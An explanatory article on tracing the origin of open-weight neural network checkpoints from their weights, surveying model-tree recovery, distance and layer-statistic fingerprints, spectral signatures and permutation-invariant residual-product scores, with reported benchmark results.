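# Identifying a model's origin from its weights, and tracing derivatives of open-weight models

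## What a checkpoint's weights can reveal about its origin

A trained neural network consists of learned numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment. Developers publish checkpoints so that others can run or build on them. The largest public collection is on the website of the company Hugging Face, where the counter on the *Models* page stood at 3,192,960 in autumn 2026.

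Many published checkpoints began as a copy of an earlier checkpoint that somebody then trained further, compressed or blended with another. The uploader may describe that history fully, partly, wrongly or not at all. Research on model origin tries to recover the history from technical evidence. The weights are an obvious source, since anyone who can download an open model can compare its weights with those in other files without running anything. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) gives the example of a legal dispute in which each side says that the other built on its proprietary model.

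A checkpoint's "origin" can mean either the earlier model that supplied its weights or the data later used to fine-tune them. A method that recovers one may not help recover the other.

### How one checkpoint becomes another

Most of a network's weights are entries in matrices. A layer's weight matrix W has one row for each output and one column for each input. The layer multiplies W by the input vector x and usually passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Training starts with random entries in each matrix and adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the network's errors. A base model is the result of a long training run on a large, general dataset.

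Fine-tuning resumes training from the base model's weights on a smaller, more specialised dataset. It changes a weight matrix W of the base model to W′ = W + D, where the displacement D is usually small compared with W. Descent is visible in the fine-tuned weights because most of their content still comes from the base model.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the number of values trained during fine-tuning. It leaves W frozen and learns two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, whose product BA is the entire change to W. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, while a LoRA adapter for it with r = 16 stores only 24,576 numbers. Every row of BA is a combination of the r rows of A, so the rank of BA (the number of independent directions in it) cannot exceed r. Horwitz and colleagues note in their heritage paper that two LoRA derivatives of one base, with ranks r₁ and r₂, therefore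 differ in each layer by a matrix of rank at most r₁ + r₂. The difference between two unrelated 768 × 768 matrices would almost certainly have the full rank of 768.

Merging combines two or more models of the same shape, in the simplest case by averaging their weights entry by entry. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, typically the smallest, and leaves the rest unchanged. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for instance by rounding it to one of 256 levels. Each of these methods starts from existing weights, so the result is a derivative of the input model or models.

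In distillation, a developer trains a "student" network to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". If the student's weights started as random numbers, they are not a modified copy of the teacher's, even if the two models' outputs are similar.

### Ancestry as inherited weights

One checkpoint descends from another if someone computed its weights by starting from the other's. Similar behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for descent, because heavy fine-tuning can make a derivative act very little like its base, and two unrelated models can give the same answers to most questions.

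Horwitz and colleagues turned this idea into a data structure called the Model Tree. Its root is a base model. Every other model has exactly one parent, the model it was directly fine-tuned from, and a parent can have any number of children. Several separate trees form a Model Graph. All the models in a tree share an architecture (the number, type and size of the layers), but models with the same architecture can belong to different trees. For example, the image models DINO and MAE both use the ViT-B/16 architecture, but each is the root of its own tree because their developers trained them separately.

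Real model families can be lopsided. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family of IBM's language model Granite 3.1, counting fine-tuned models, quantized copies and adapters as offspring. The family had 147 members over five generations. The base model had eighteen children, five fine-tuned and the rest quantized, and only two of the eighteen had descendants of their own.

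A distilled student that began from random weights is not a derivative of its teacher, but one that began from some of the teacher's layers is. If the developer instead started the student from a third model, the student is a derivative of that model and only learned from the teacher. Evidence from outputs may then point to the teacher and evidence from weights to the third model, and both can be right.

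A merge has two parents, so a family that includes one is no longer a tree. Laufer and colleagues found merges considerably rarer than other kinds of derivative. A merge can resemble one parent much more than the other. In a small experiment for the heritage paper, Horwitz and colleagues averaged three pretrained image models in pairs, fine-tuned the results, and compared them with the three original families by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. They identified both parents every time, but the equal blend of DINO and a model trained on the ImageNet photo collection scored 0.976 against the ImageNet family and only 0.192 against DINO's. The likely reason is that the ImageNet model's weights are larger. If they are about five times as large as DINO's, a plain average will mostly resemble the ImageNet model.

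Two models trained on the same data from different random starting weights share no ancestry, and their weights end up far apart. Horwitz and colleagues cite earlier work in which such models reached closely related solutions only after their internal units were reordered, whereas models fine-tuned from a common starting point stayed close to it. Two runs that begin from the same saved random weights are a borderline case, because strictly they have a common ancestor, but it is untrained.

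A LoRA adapter uploaded on its own is also a difficult case, because the file holds the low-rank matrices A and B but none of the base model's weights. Strictly speaking, the derivative is the base model with the adapter added.

### What the public record leaves out

A model's parent sometimes has to be inferred because uploaders don't always name it. *What Linear Probes Miss* (Heo, Seo and Yoo, 2026) reports that approximately 23% of Hugging Face models have incomplete or missing documentation, a figure taken from a 2024 study by Pepe and colleagues. Laufer and colleagues found a larger gap. Of 1.86 million models, 67.04% had a model card, the page on which an uploader describes a model, and about a third had none.

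A card is of little use here unless it names the parent. For the heritage paper, Horwitz and colleagues examined more than 800,000 models, at least 36% of which had no card. They used the language model Llama 3 to read the other models' cards, and about 35% of those held nothing useful about the pretrained model. In total, about 60% of the models had no card or an uninformative one. Many of the informative cards named only the root of the tree. After reading 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones identified the direct parent. On that estimate, at most about 165,000 models, a fifth of the total, had a usable record of their immediate origin.

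Newer figures from structured tags are similar. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that 29.6% of 1,922,385 models carried a tag naming a base model and that 7.1% declared their training datasets. The first figure somewhat overstates how much documentation is missing, since a model trained from scratch has no base model to name. This doesn't apply to the second figure, because every trained model had training data.

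*When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study that applied a stricter test to 1.82 million models and found that 96% had at least one critical metadata field missing or wrong. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, found model-card information sparse or absent even among 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. Some of the missing information may be in the wrong place. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), a survey of 50 people who publish models and 95 who use them, found that metadata was often misplaced. Under 32% of the respondents traced a model's lineage further back than its immediate parent.

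The collection has roughly quadrupled since late September 2024, when it held about 800,000 models. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,669,500 public repositories as of 28 February 2026, but this includes some without usable checkpoints. Of the 1.94 million repositories at least six months old, half were smaller than 300 MiB, a cut-off Wu and colleagues chose because repositories without model files tend to be small.

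The problem is tractable because a few base models have most of the known descendants. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 250,000 Hugging Face models with known pretraining. Twenty Model Trees covered half of them, and the 196 trees with at least 100 members covered over 70%. A reference library of about 200 base models would therefore include the base of most models in that sample. However, the sample came from a late September 2024 snapshot and included only models whose cards named a base. Most models' cards did not, and inference from weights would matter most for those models. Their origins could be concentrated in fewer base models or spread across more.

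Later figures group derivatives by the developer of the base model, which is a coarser unit because one developer may release many separately trained bases. The analyst firm Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 Hugging Face report that counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the model series of the Chinese company Alibaba, and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. By 1 December the Qwen figure had passed 170,000, according to the Chinese news report *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (凤凰网, 2026). Qwen derivatives then made up between 5 and 6% of all models on Hugging Face. This share looks small next to the 2024 result mainly because the total now includes models that declare no base.

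### Four questions about one mislabelled upload

Suppose a laboratory pretrains a base model, Alder. A second group fine-tunes Alder into a general chat model, Birch. A third party fine-tunes Birch on hospital discharge letters, uploads the result as ClinicChat, and claims on the model card that it was trained from scratch. (The names are invented.) An investigator with the files could ask four questions.

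Shared ancestry is a symmetric relation, and two checkpoints can share ancestry without either being derived from the other. If another developer has fine-tuned Alder into a coding model, that model shares ancestry with ClinicChat, though the two developers may never have heard of each other.

Birch's makers and ClinicChat's uploader may each claim that the other's model is the copy. Any measure of the distance between the two files is the same in both directions, so it cannot be used to tell which model came first. Upload dates are weak evidence because the true author may have published late. The investigator needs a property of the weights that changes in a consistent direction during training.

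To identify a checkpoint's base, the investigator compares it with a list of candidates and either names one or concludes that none fits. For ClinicChat, the right answer is Alder. This shows that the model card is false, but it leaves out Birch, the intermediate step, whose licence may also bind the uploader.

ClinicChat was fine-tuned on discharge letters, which is independent of the other facts about its origin. Another team could fine-tune an unrelated base model on the same letters, and the two models would then have the same fine-tuning data but no common ancestor. ClinicChat and the coding model do have a common ancestor, although their fine-tuning data is completely different.

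Papers on identifying models from their weights often address this last question, about the data. Heo and colleagues present their method as a way to find suitable checkpoints among millions of poorly documented ones, and on a benchmark called Model Jungle it predicts the classes on which each model was fine-tuned. In *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, Horwitz and colleagues use ancestry only as a means to this end, sorting models by tree so that differences between base models do not obscure the fainter signs of the fine-tuning data.

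### Why an exact comparison of files fails

The simplest test would check whether ClinicChat's file matches a known one. Repositories and download tools do this with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string, 256 bits long in the case of the widely used SHA-256. Two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical, so comparing hashes would expose an uploader who had merely renamed Alder.

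A cryptographic hash fails to match a checkpoint after any edit because it is designed to be sensitive to every change. Changing a single bit of the input flips about half of the output bits unpredictably, so the hashes of two nearly identical files look as unrelated as those of any two files. One step of fine-tuning is enough to change the hash this way, and so is rounding the weights to a lower precision. Hashing each weight matrix separately would help a little, since some fine-tuners freeze whole layers and those would still match. For layers that have changed, the investigator needs a measure that changes gradually as the weights do.

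Gradual measures have their own problem, which a very small network can illustrate. The network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. Hidden unit 1 has input weights (2, −1), and hidden unit 2 has (0, 3). The output is a weighted sum of the two hidden units, with weights (4, −2). For the input (3, 1), the hidden units give 5 and 3, and the output is 4·5 − 2·3 = 14.

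Swapping the two hidden units, along with their output weights, gives a first unit with input weights (0, 3), a second with (2, −1), and output weights of −2 and 4. The same input still gives −2·3 + 4·5 = 14, and every other input also gives the same output as before, because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. But in the file, the numbers 2, −1, 0, 3, 4, −2 have become 0, 3, 2, −1, −2, 4, so all six positions have changed. Although the two networks are equivalent, the straight-line distance between their lists of weights is about 10.6, which is more than the original list's distance of about 5.8 from a list of zeros.

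The same holds in larger networks. If a matrix P reorders the hidden units, replacing the first layer's weights W₁ with PW₁ and the next layer's weights W₂ with W₂Pᵀ leaves the network's output unchanged. A hidden layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and real layers have hundreds or thousands of units. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists other changes that preserve a network's function. For example, if a network rescales a layer's output to a standard range, multiplying that layer's weights by a positive constant does not change the result.

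Ordinary fine-tuning does not shuffle the units, so each weight in ClinicChat is in the same position as its counterpart in Alder, and directly subtracting one model's weights from the other's makes sense. An uploader who wanted to hide the connection could shuffle the units in seconds without reducing the model's quality, but ClinicChat would still be descended from Alder.

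## Matching a checkpoint to its family by distance and layer statistics

The simplest way to find a checkpoint's family is to treat the checkpoint as a point in space and look for the closest known family. The first step is to flatten the weights, which means writing the entries of one or more matrices as a single long list. Averaging the lists of a family's known members gives the family's centre, X̂ₖ. A new checkpoint X then goes to the family with the nearest centre:

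R(X) = argminₖ ‖X − X̂ₖ‖

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, and argminₖ means the value of k that makes this distance smallest.

Suppose each model has only two weights. The known members of family A are at (1.8, 1.1), (2.2, 0.9) and (2.0, 1.0), so the family's centre is (2, 1). Family B has members at (−1.2, 3.1) and (−0.8, 2.9), so its centre is (−1, 3). A checkpoint at (2.3, 0.6) is 0.5 from A's centre and about 4.1 from B's, so the nearest-centre rule assigns it to A. The rule would also assign a checkpoint at (9, −7) to A, although it is about 10.6 from A's centre, because some family is always the nearest. An investigator who wants "none of these" to be a possible answer has to set a maximum distance.

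Clustering can find the families when nobody has listed them in advance. Hierarchical clustering starts with every model in its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups. A sudden jump in the distance between the groups being joined suggests where to stop. Horwitz and colleagues applied this in their Tree Experts paper to Model Jungle, a benchmark they built from 14,000 fine-tuned image models, and the clusters matched the Model Trees perfectly. They computed the distances from a single layer, which let them cluster up to 10,000 models in under five minutes.

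That test was fairly easy. One of Model Jungle's four trees of image classifiers has a different architecture from the rest, so the shapes of its matrices would distinguish it. The other three share an architecture, but their developers pretrained them with different methods. The test also included no models from outside the four trees.

### Why the nearest centre is usually the right one

A fine-tuned model's weights stay much closer to their starting point than the weights of two independently trained models are to each other. Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, pretrained ten small image models and fine-tuned each in 24 ways. The fine-tuned models were 325 units from their starting points on average, while the pretrained models were 2,753 apart. Seven of the ten differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in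 training, and these were still 2,689 apart.

Geometry explains most of the gap. Two vectors of many unrelated numbers centred on zero are almost at right angles, so by Pythagoras the distance between them is about 1.4 times their length. The three models pretrained without labels fit this closely, with an average length of 2,568 and an average distance of 3,640. The seven trained with labels are somewhat further apart than this rule predicts.

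The distance from the base depends heavily on how the fine-tuning was done. Among the reasonably accurate models that Falk and colleagues fine-tuned, those trained with AdamW, a common optimizer, moved 448 units on average, while those trained with plain stochastic gradient descent moved 3.2. Distance from the base is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned. *Model Stock* (2024) reports a much more regular pattern, in which fine-tuned models' distances from their common centre varied by less than 0.1%. Models in a repository are trained with many different optimizers and learning rates, so distances within a family will vary more, and a cut-off distance has to allow for that.

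### Where raw distance fails

Subtraction needs two matrices of the same shape, so a derivative with narrower layers can't be compared entry by entry with its base. If somebody has removed whole layers, the investigator must first work out which base layer each remaining layer corresponds to.

Reordering the hidden units defeats the comparison even when the shapes match. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reordered the hidden units of the language model Llama-2-7B, and the cosine similarity between the original and reordered weights fell to 0.00 in the affected layers.

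Long further training weakens the match more gradually. If the accumulated change is γ times as long as the original weight list and at right angles to it, the cosine similarity to the base is 1/√(1 + γ²). Zhang and colleagues imitated such a change with random noise and measured 0.70 at γ = 1 and 0.44 at γ = 2, almost exactly as the formula predicts. Assigning a model to the nearest family centre can still work after a fixed cut-off fails. At γ = 3, the distance from the model to its own base is three times the base's length, and the distance to an unrelated base of the same size is about 3.3 times that length. Its own base is still slightly nearer, but any sensible cut-off would have rejected the match. Real training can also shrink the original weights, and then an unrelated family with small weights may become the nearest.

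### One number per layer

Reducing each matrix to a single number makes models of different sizes comparable. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer has four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) that control how information moves between words. Most current models also have three feed-forward matrices per layer, which process each word's representation separately.

In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) calculated the standard deviation of each of the four attention matrices in every layer, which measures how widely a matrix's entries spread around their average. A model with 32 layers therefore gives four sequences of 32 numbers. They compared corresponding sequences from two models by Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the sequences rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. If one model had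 fewer layers, they interpolated its sequences to match the other's length.

The curves of known derivatives nearly coincided with those of their bases, both for Nvidia's fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B and for a Qwen model that its developers had converted into a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its parts for each input. Most other pairs among twelve models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, although pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Yoon and colleagues used the method to argue that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen2.5-14B, an argument that depends on how reliably a high correlation indicates derivation. They warn that the method may not work on models with fewer than a billion parameters.

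A later test found many high correlations between unrelated models. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, computed the standard-deviation score for 27 pairs of language models from different developers. Fifteen pairs scored above 0.7 and six above 0.9. Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B, which have no common base, scored 0.956.

Findings also conflict on how stable the statistic is. *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (2025) reports that LoRA fine-tuning quickly changed a model's standard deviations, and that different models trained on the same dataset came to have similar ones. If so, the statistic would partly reflect the fine-tuning data, not only the base model. This is hard to reconcile with the near-identical curves of known derivatives. A change that is uncorrelated with the original weights and 5% as large raises their standard deviation by only about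 0.1%, so a rapid shift would require an unusually large update.

### Spectral energy and the Trace score

Chen and colleagues summarise each matrix by its singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. A two-by-two matrix turns the circle of inputs of length 1 into an ellipse, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipse's half-axes. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has singular values of about 6.71 and 2.24. With more inputs, the ellipse is replaced by its higher-dimensional counterpart.

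The spectral energy used in their score is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. In the example it is √(45 + 5), or about 7.07. The matrix's squared entries have the same sum, 9 + 16 + 25 = 50, so a program can find the spectral energy without computing any singular values.

The Trace score compares two models in three steps:

1. For each of the seven matrix types, list the spectral energy layer by layer.
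2. Stretch the shorter model's list to the length of the longer one by linear interpolation.
3. Take the Pearson correlation for each matrix type and average the seven results.

Suppose a three-layer model has energies of 10, 14 and 12 for one matrix type. The list becomes 10, 12, 14, 13, 12 when stretched to five layers. If a five-layer model has energies of 20, 25, 28, 27 and 24, the correlation between the two lists is 0.98, even though those values are about twice as large.

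The average weight in a matrix is usually near zero, which makes the spectral energy almost exactly the standard deviation times the square root of the number of entries. For any one matrix type, the number of entries is normally the same in every layer, and Pearson correlation ignores constant factors, so the sequences of spectral energies and standard deviations contain nearly the same information. Any disagreement between Trace and the older score must therefore come mainly from which matrices they use and how they combine the correlations. Trace includes the feed-forward matrices, which the older score leaves out.

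Chen and colleagues tested Trace on three kinds of pair. In independent pairs, the models come from different developers. In same-series pairs, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, the models share a developer, a design and a training procedure but differ in size. In shared-base pairs, the models began from the same pretrained weights. Only shared-base pairs necessarily involve inherited weights, though same-series pairs may involve them too. The paper counts over 110 pairs, but half are copies of the other half with slight random noise added to the weights. The scores for the 57 unaltered pairs follow.

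| Group | Pairs | Standard-deviation score | Trace score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent origin | 27 | 0.48–0.96 | 0.03–0.62 |
| Same series | 10 | 0.57–0.99 | 0.45–0.93 |
| Shared base | 20 | 0.997–1.000 | 0.997–1.000 |

Both scores separate shared-base pairs from the rest without error, but telling same-series pairs from independent pairs is harder. Chen and colleagues measured this by AUROC, here the chance that a random same-series pair scores higher than a random independent pair, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Trace reached 0.850 and the standard-deviation score 0.655. AWM, an earlier fingerprint built to survive reordering, reached only 0.256, so it usually ranked the independent pair higher. All three had an AUROC of 1.000 for separating same-series from shared-base pairs.

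The 0.850 may understate Trace's performance. The scores listed for the unaltered pairs give about 0.96, and much of the difference comes from the noisy copies. Noise lowered the Trace score for Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B from 0.617 to 0.029, while their standard-deviation score stayed at 0.566. Noise this slight should barely affect spectral energy either, so the drop is more likely due to a processing error than to real sensitivity to noise.

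Even without noise, the groups overlap. The unrelated Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B scored 0.622, while the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 scored only 0.451. Pairs of one Qwen2.5 and one Qwen3 model averaged 0.479, between the averages for independent models (0.311) and models in the same series (0.650). Chen and colleagues conclude that Trace measures a degree of relatedness and that the three groups are only reference points.

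Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8×7B may also be in the wrong group. They count as same-series, but their AWM score was 0.667, while no other same-series pair scored above 0.09. Their score is most likely high because Mixtral inherited some of Mistral's weights.

Trace can't distinguish between derivatives of one base because they all score close to 1. To tell them apart, Chen and colleagues compare the directions that each matrix stretches most, averaging the cosines of the largest angles between the two models' sets of directions. This alignment score was 0.976 when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10% of an instruction dataset, and 0.889 when they used the full dataset. Rounding Qwen2.5-7B to four bits per weight lowered the score to 0.357 without any training, so a low score does not show that a model was heavily fine-tuned.

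### The shape of the spectrum

Spectral energy combines all of a matrix's singular values into one total, which loses the balance between large and small ones. Zhang and colleagues measure that balance. They square the singular values and fit a power law to the larger half, so that the frequency of a value λ is roughly proportional to λ^−α. The exponent α is smaller when a few values are far larger than the rest. Their estimate, with the n squared values in increasing order and k = n/2, is

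α = 1 + k / Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ ln(λₙ₋ᵢ₊₁ / λₙ₋ₖ)

For the values 1, 2, 4 and 8, k is 2 and the sum is ln(8/2) + ln(4/2) ≈ 2.08, so α ≈ 1.96. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant changes every λ by the same factor, so their ratios don't change. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the singular values. A model's signature is the list of its exponents by layer and matrix type, and the similarity of two models is the average correlation between the rank orders of their lists.

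Zhang and colleagues used this to match 128 derivatives to eight base models, and 126 of the matches (98.44%) were correct. The errors were mainly between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B. As with Model Jungle, the correct base was always among the candidates.

One method for comparing models of different depths matches their layers in order and can skip some. This suits a derivative with deleted layers better than stretching one model's sequence of layers to fit the other's. In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the method skipped four layers and gave a similarity of 0.89. The unrelated Qwen2.5-7B still scored 0.77.

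*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a different measure of shape. The method takes one feed-forward matrix per layer, divides its largest singular values by their sum, and computes the entropy of the resulting proportions. Raising e to that entropy gives an effective number of directions, which is low when a few directions dominate. The method averages these numbers within eight segments of the model's depth and compares two models by the squared Pearson correlation between their eight averages.

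On 120 pairs, the AUROC ranged from 0.945 to 0.987, depending on the number of singular values kept. In the best setting, a cut-off of 0.9 caught 90% of related pairs and wrongly accepted four of the 90 unrelated ones (4.44%). At that rate, comparing one checkpoint with a library of 200 base models would produce about nine false matches. If the eight averages were independent random numbers, a score above 0.9 would occur only about once in 3,000 comparisons, far less often than four in 90. Unrelated models must therefore follow partly similar patterns from their first layers to their last.

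### Shared recipe or inherited weights

Two models may have similar layer statistics because one inherited the other's weights, or because their developers used a similar recipe of architecture, data and training settings. There is good evidence that the recipe matters. Falk and colleagues measured the kurtosis of the weights in their ten pretrained models. Kurtosis is higher when a set of weights contains more extreme values. It averaged 0.85 for the seven models trained with labels and 3.06 for the three trained without, with little variation inside either group. The seven share no ancestor and their weights are thousands of units apart, yet their kurtosis is similar.

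The signature of Zhang and colleagues also develops during pretraining. The exponents were large and uniform across layers at random initialization and settled into a lasting pattern after about 16,000 steps. Two developers with similar training recipes could end up with similar patterns from different random weights. This seems to have happened with the first Llama-7B and Llama-2-7B. Their raw weights have a cosine similarity of 0.01, as expected of independent runs, but their signatures score 0.92, higher than the 0.80 to 0.87 that a merged model scored against the three models it was made from.

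Outputs show the same effect. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the words that models ranked most likely after 250 short prompts. After a correction for shared vocabulary, similarity averaged 0.35 between Pythia models of different sizes, which share training data but no weights, and 0.33 between fine-tuned models and their bases. A Pythia pair also had the highest Trace score of any same-series pair, at 0.930.

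A Trace score near 1 is strong evidence of a shared base if the alternative is a different developer's model or another size from the same series. It is weaker evidence if the alternative is a model of the same size, trained with the same recipe from new random weights. Chen and colleagues did not include such a pair, which would be the hardest test. A low Trace score is good evidence against simple descent, since the score stayed at 0.999 or above through four-bit rounding, the removal of 30% of the weights, and merging. It is less reliable if the uploader may have edited the weights to lower the score. In a test of their own fingerprint, He and colleagues used such edits to lower a true derivative's score to 0.891, just under their cut-off, while its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by only 3%.

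Raw distance has the opposite weakness and can miss a real relationship. Independently trained models have weights almost at right angles to each other, even when their recipes are similar, so two large models whose weights nearly coincide must share an ancestor. But a large distance is weak evidence that two models are unrelated, because reordering one model's units also produces it. The reordered copy of Llama-2-7B had a raw similarity of 0.00 in the affected layers and a signature score of 1.00. The first Llama, which is not a copy, had a raw similarity of 0.01 and a signature score of 0.92.

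## Fingerprints that survive reordering and rescaling of weights

Comparing two models' weights by raw distance fails when the hidden units of one have been reordered, and statistics that ignore the order can give a high score to a model that is not a copy. Another approach is to multiply certain pairs of weight matrices together and compare the products. Reordering or rescaling the hidden units changes the two matrices in opposite ways, so the changes cancel in the product, while most of the detail in the individual weights remains.

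### How the product cancels arbitrary choices

The small network from the earlier example has two hidden units with input weights (2, −1) and (0, 3) and output weights 4 and −2. Multiplying each unit's input weights by its output weight and adding the results gives 4·(2, −1) − 2·(0, 3) = (8, −10). Swapping the units changes the order of the two terms but not their sum.

Rescaling doesn't change the sum either. If the first unit's input weights become ten times as large, (20, −10), and its output weight a tenth as large, 0.4, the unit still contributes (8, −4). The network's outputs also stay the same, because the unit's output becomes ten times as large and the smaller output weight cancels the increase.

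For a whole layer, let W_in have one row per hidden unit and W_out one column per hidden unit, and let M = W_out W_in. Reordering the units with a matrix P and then rescaling them with a diagonal matrix D of positive numbers turns W_in into DPW_in and W_out into W_outPᵀD⁻¹. The new product is

W_out Pᵀ D⁻¹ D P W_in = W_out Pᵀ P W_in = W_out W_in = M

M leaves out the nonlinear step between the two matrices, so it does not fully describe what the layer computes. For the input (1, 3), the small network's output is −18 because its first hidden unit is off, but the product gives 8·1 − 10·3 = −22. A fingerprint only has to be the same for equivalent copies, so this omission does not matter.

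Most modern networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction F(x) to its input x. The list of d numbers that passes from block to block is called the residual stream. W_in reads from the stream and W_out writes back to it, so M is a d × d matrix whose rows and columns both refer to positions in the stream. Ordinary fine-tuning does not rearrange these positions, so an investigator can compare the M matrices of two checkpoints entry by entry.

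### Centred residual signatures

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, built a score on these products for pairs of checkpoints with the same number of blocks and the same width d. It takes six steps:

1. Compute M = W_out W_in for each block.
2. Subtract the part of M that lies along the identity matrix I, leaving R = M − (tr M / d) I. The trace, tr M, is the sum of the diagonal entries.
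3. Write R as one long list and divide it by its length. This gives the block's signature, φ.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between every signature in checkpoint A and every signature in checkpoint B, reducing it for blocks with an unusually weak trace.
5. Pair each block of A with a different block of B so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
6. Average the similarities of the L matched pairs: S(A, B) = (1/L) Σ ⟨φᴬ, φᴮ⟩.

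Step 5 uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the matching with the highest total similarity. Suppose block 1 of A has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to blocks 1 and 2 of B, and block 2 of A has similarities of 0.7 and 0.1. The algorithm matches block 1 of A with block 2 of B, and block 2 of A with block 1 of B, for a total of 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. Taking the highest value first would give only 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. If a derivative's blocks are still in order, the best matching should pair block 1 with block 1, block 2 with block 2, and so on.

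The score is 1 for identical checkpoints and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thakur and Khoury set a cut-off by scoring the reference checkpoint against independently trained models. They count a suspect model as related only if it scores higher than all of these.

### Why the identity part has to go

Training gives residual blocks a feature they share regardless of ancestry. The diagonal entries of M have a surprisingly large sum, usually negative. Thakur and Khoury measure this by |tr M| / ‖M‖, where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The feature is regular enough that they could use it to match each W_in with its W_out in every block they tested from six language model families. In a 24-block network trained without the "add to the input" connections, the pairing was right 3% of the time, which is no better than chance.

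Because independently trained models all have this feature, it can't show that two models are related. A verifier that used only this feature had an AUROC of 0.417 on 24-block networks, slightly worse than guessing.

Leaving it in M would also make unrelated models look alike. Suppose one model's M has rows (−3, 1) and (0, −1), and another's has rows (−1, 2) and (0, −3). Their cosine similarity is 0.64. Both have a trace of −4, so step 2 adds 2 to each diagonal entry, giving rows (−1, 1) and (0, 1) for the first model and (1, 2) and (0, −1) for the second. Their similarity is now zero, so all of the original 0.64 came from the diagonal average of −2 that both matrices shared.

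The effect is much smaller in a real language model. On Thakur and Khoury's GPT-2 models, centring reduced the average similarity of independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015. They report an average |tr M|² / ‖M‖² of 9.4, which, divided by the width of 384, gives the identity about 2.4% of the squared length. Two models with nothing else in common would then have a similarity of about 0.024, close to the measured 0.027. Both the centred and uncentred versions separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly, so centring only widened the margin on this benchmark.

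### Results on models with known ancestry

The first benchmark has 52 pairs of small networks with 16 blocks and a width of 48. Thakur and Khoury trained two root models on artificial regression tasks and made 15 derivatives of each by fine-tuning on the same task, fine-tuning on a new one, adding noise, pruning and quantizing. These gave 30 related pairs. For the 22 unrelated pairs, they matched the roots with 16 networks trained from other random seeds and six distilled students.

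For the second benchmark, they trained eight GPT-2 models of about 30 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories and kept three for testing. Each of the three had seven derivatives, which gave 21 related pairs. Of the 24 unrelated pairs, three involved a distilled student and 21 were pairs of separately trained roots.

The AUROC was 1.0 on both benchmarks. On the GPT-2 models, the average score was 0.999 after quantization, 0.998 after merging in a LoRA adapter, 0.980 after another pass through the training data and 0.937 after pruning. The lowest score for any derivative was 0.855, with 70% of the weights removed, and the highest for any unrelated model was 0.004.

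The separately trained GPT-2 roots share a recipe but have different starting weights. Chen and colleagues' test of layer statistics did not include this hard case. Pairs of these roots scored 0.003 on average, which is good evidence that the score depends on inherited weights rather than the recipe, at least for models of this size.

Distilled students averaged 0.002, so the method correctly classified them as unrelated to their teachers. But this was a mild test of imitation, because the students' top prediction matched the teacher's 79% of the time, only 1.4 percentage points more often than an independently trained model's did.

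Plain cosine similarity of the weights also had an AUROC of 1.0 on both benchmarks, so the products have no advantage when the hidden units keep their original order. When Thakur and Khoury reordered the units in the small networks, the AUROC of cosine similarity fell to 0.86, while the centred score did not change. They also reordered the units in fine-tuned versions of four public models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This lowered the weight cosine by between 0.93 and 0.99 and changed the centred score by less than one ten-millionth.

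An investigator could instead search for the ordering that best aligns the two models and then compare them directly. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, this was as accurate as the centred score but took 388 milliseconds per GPT-2 pair rather than 5.

A model that inherits only part of its weights from another gets an intermediate score. Thakur and Khoury tested this by copying between 0 and 16 of a network's 16 blocks into an unrelated network, or by blending two networks in varying proportions. The score rose with the inherited share, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

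They then compared Llama-2-7B with ten public checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Relation to Llama-2-7B | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | derivative | 0.996 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | derivative | 0.995 |
| CodeLlama-7B | derivative | 0.336 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | independent | 0.0004 |
| Six others | independent | −0.00005 to 0.00002 |

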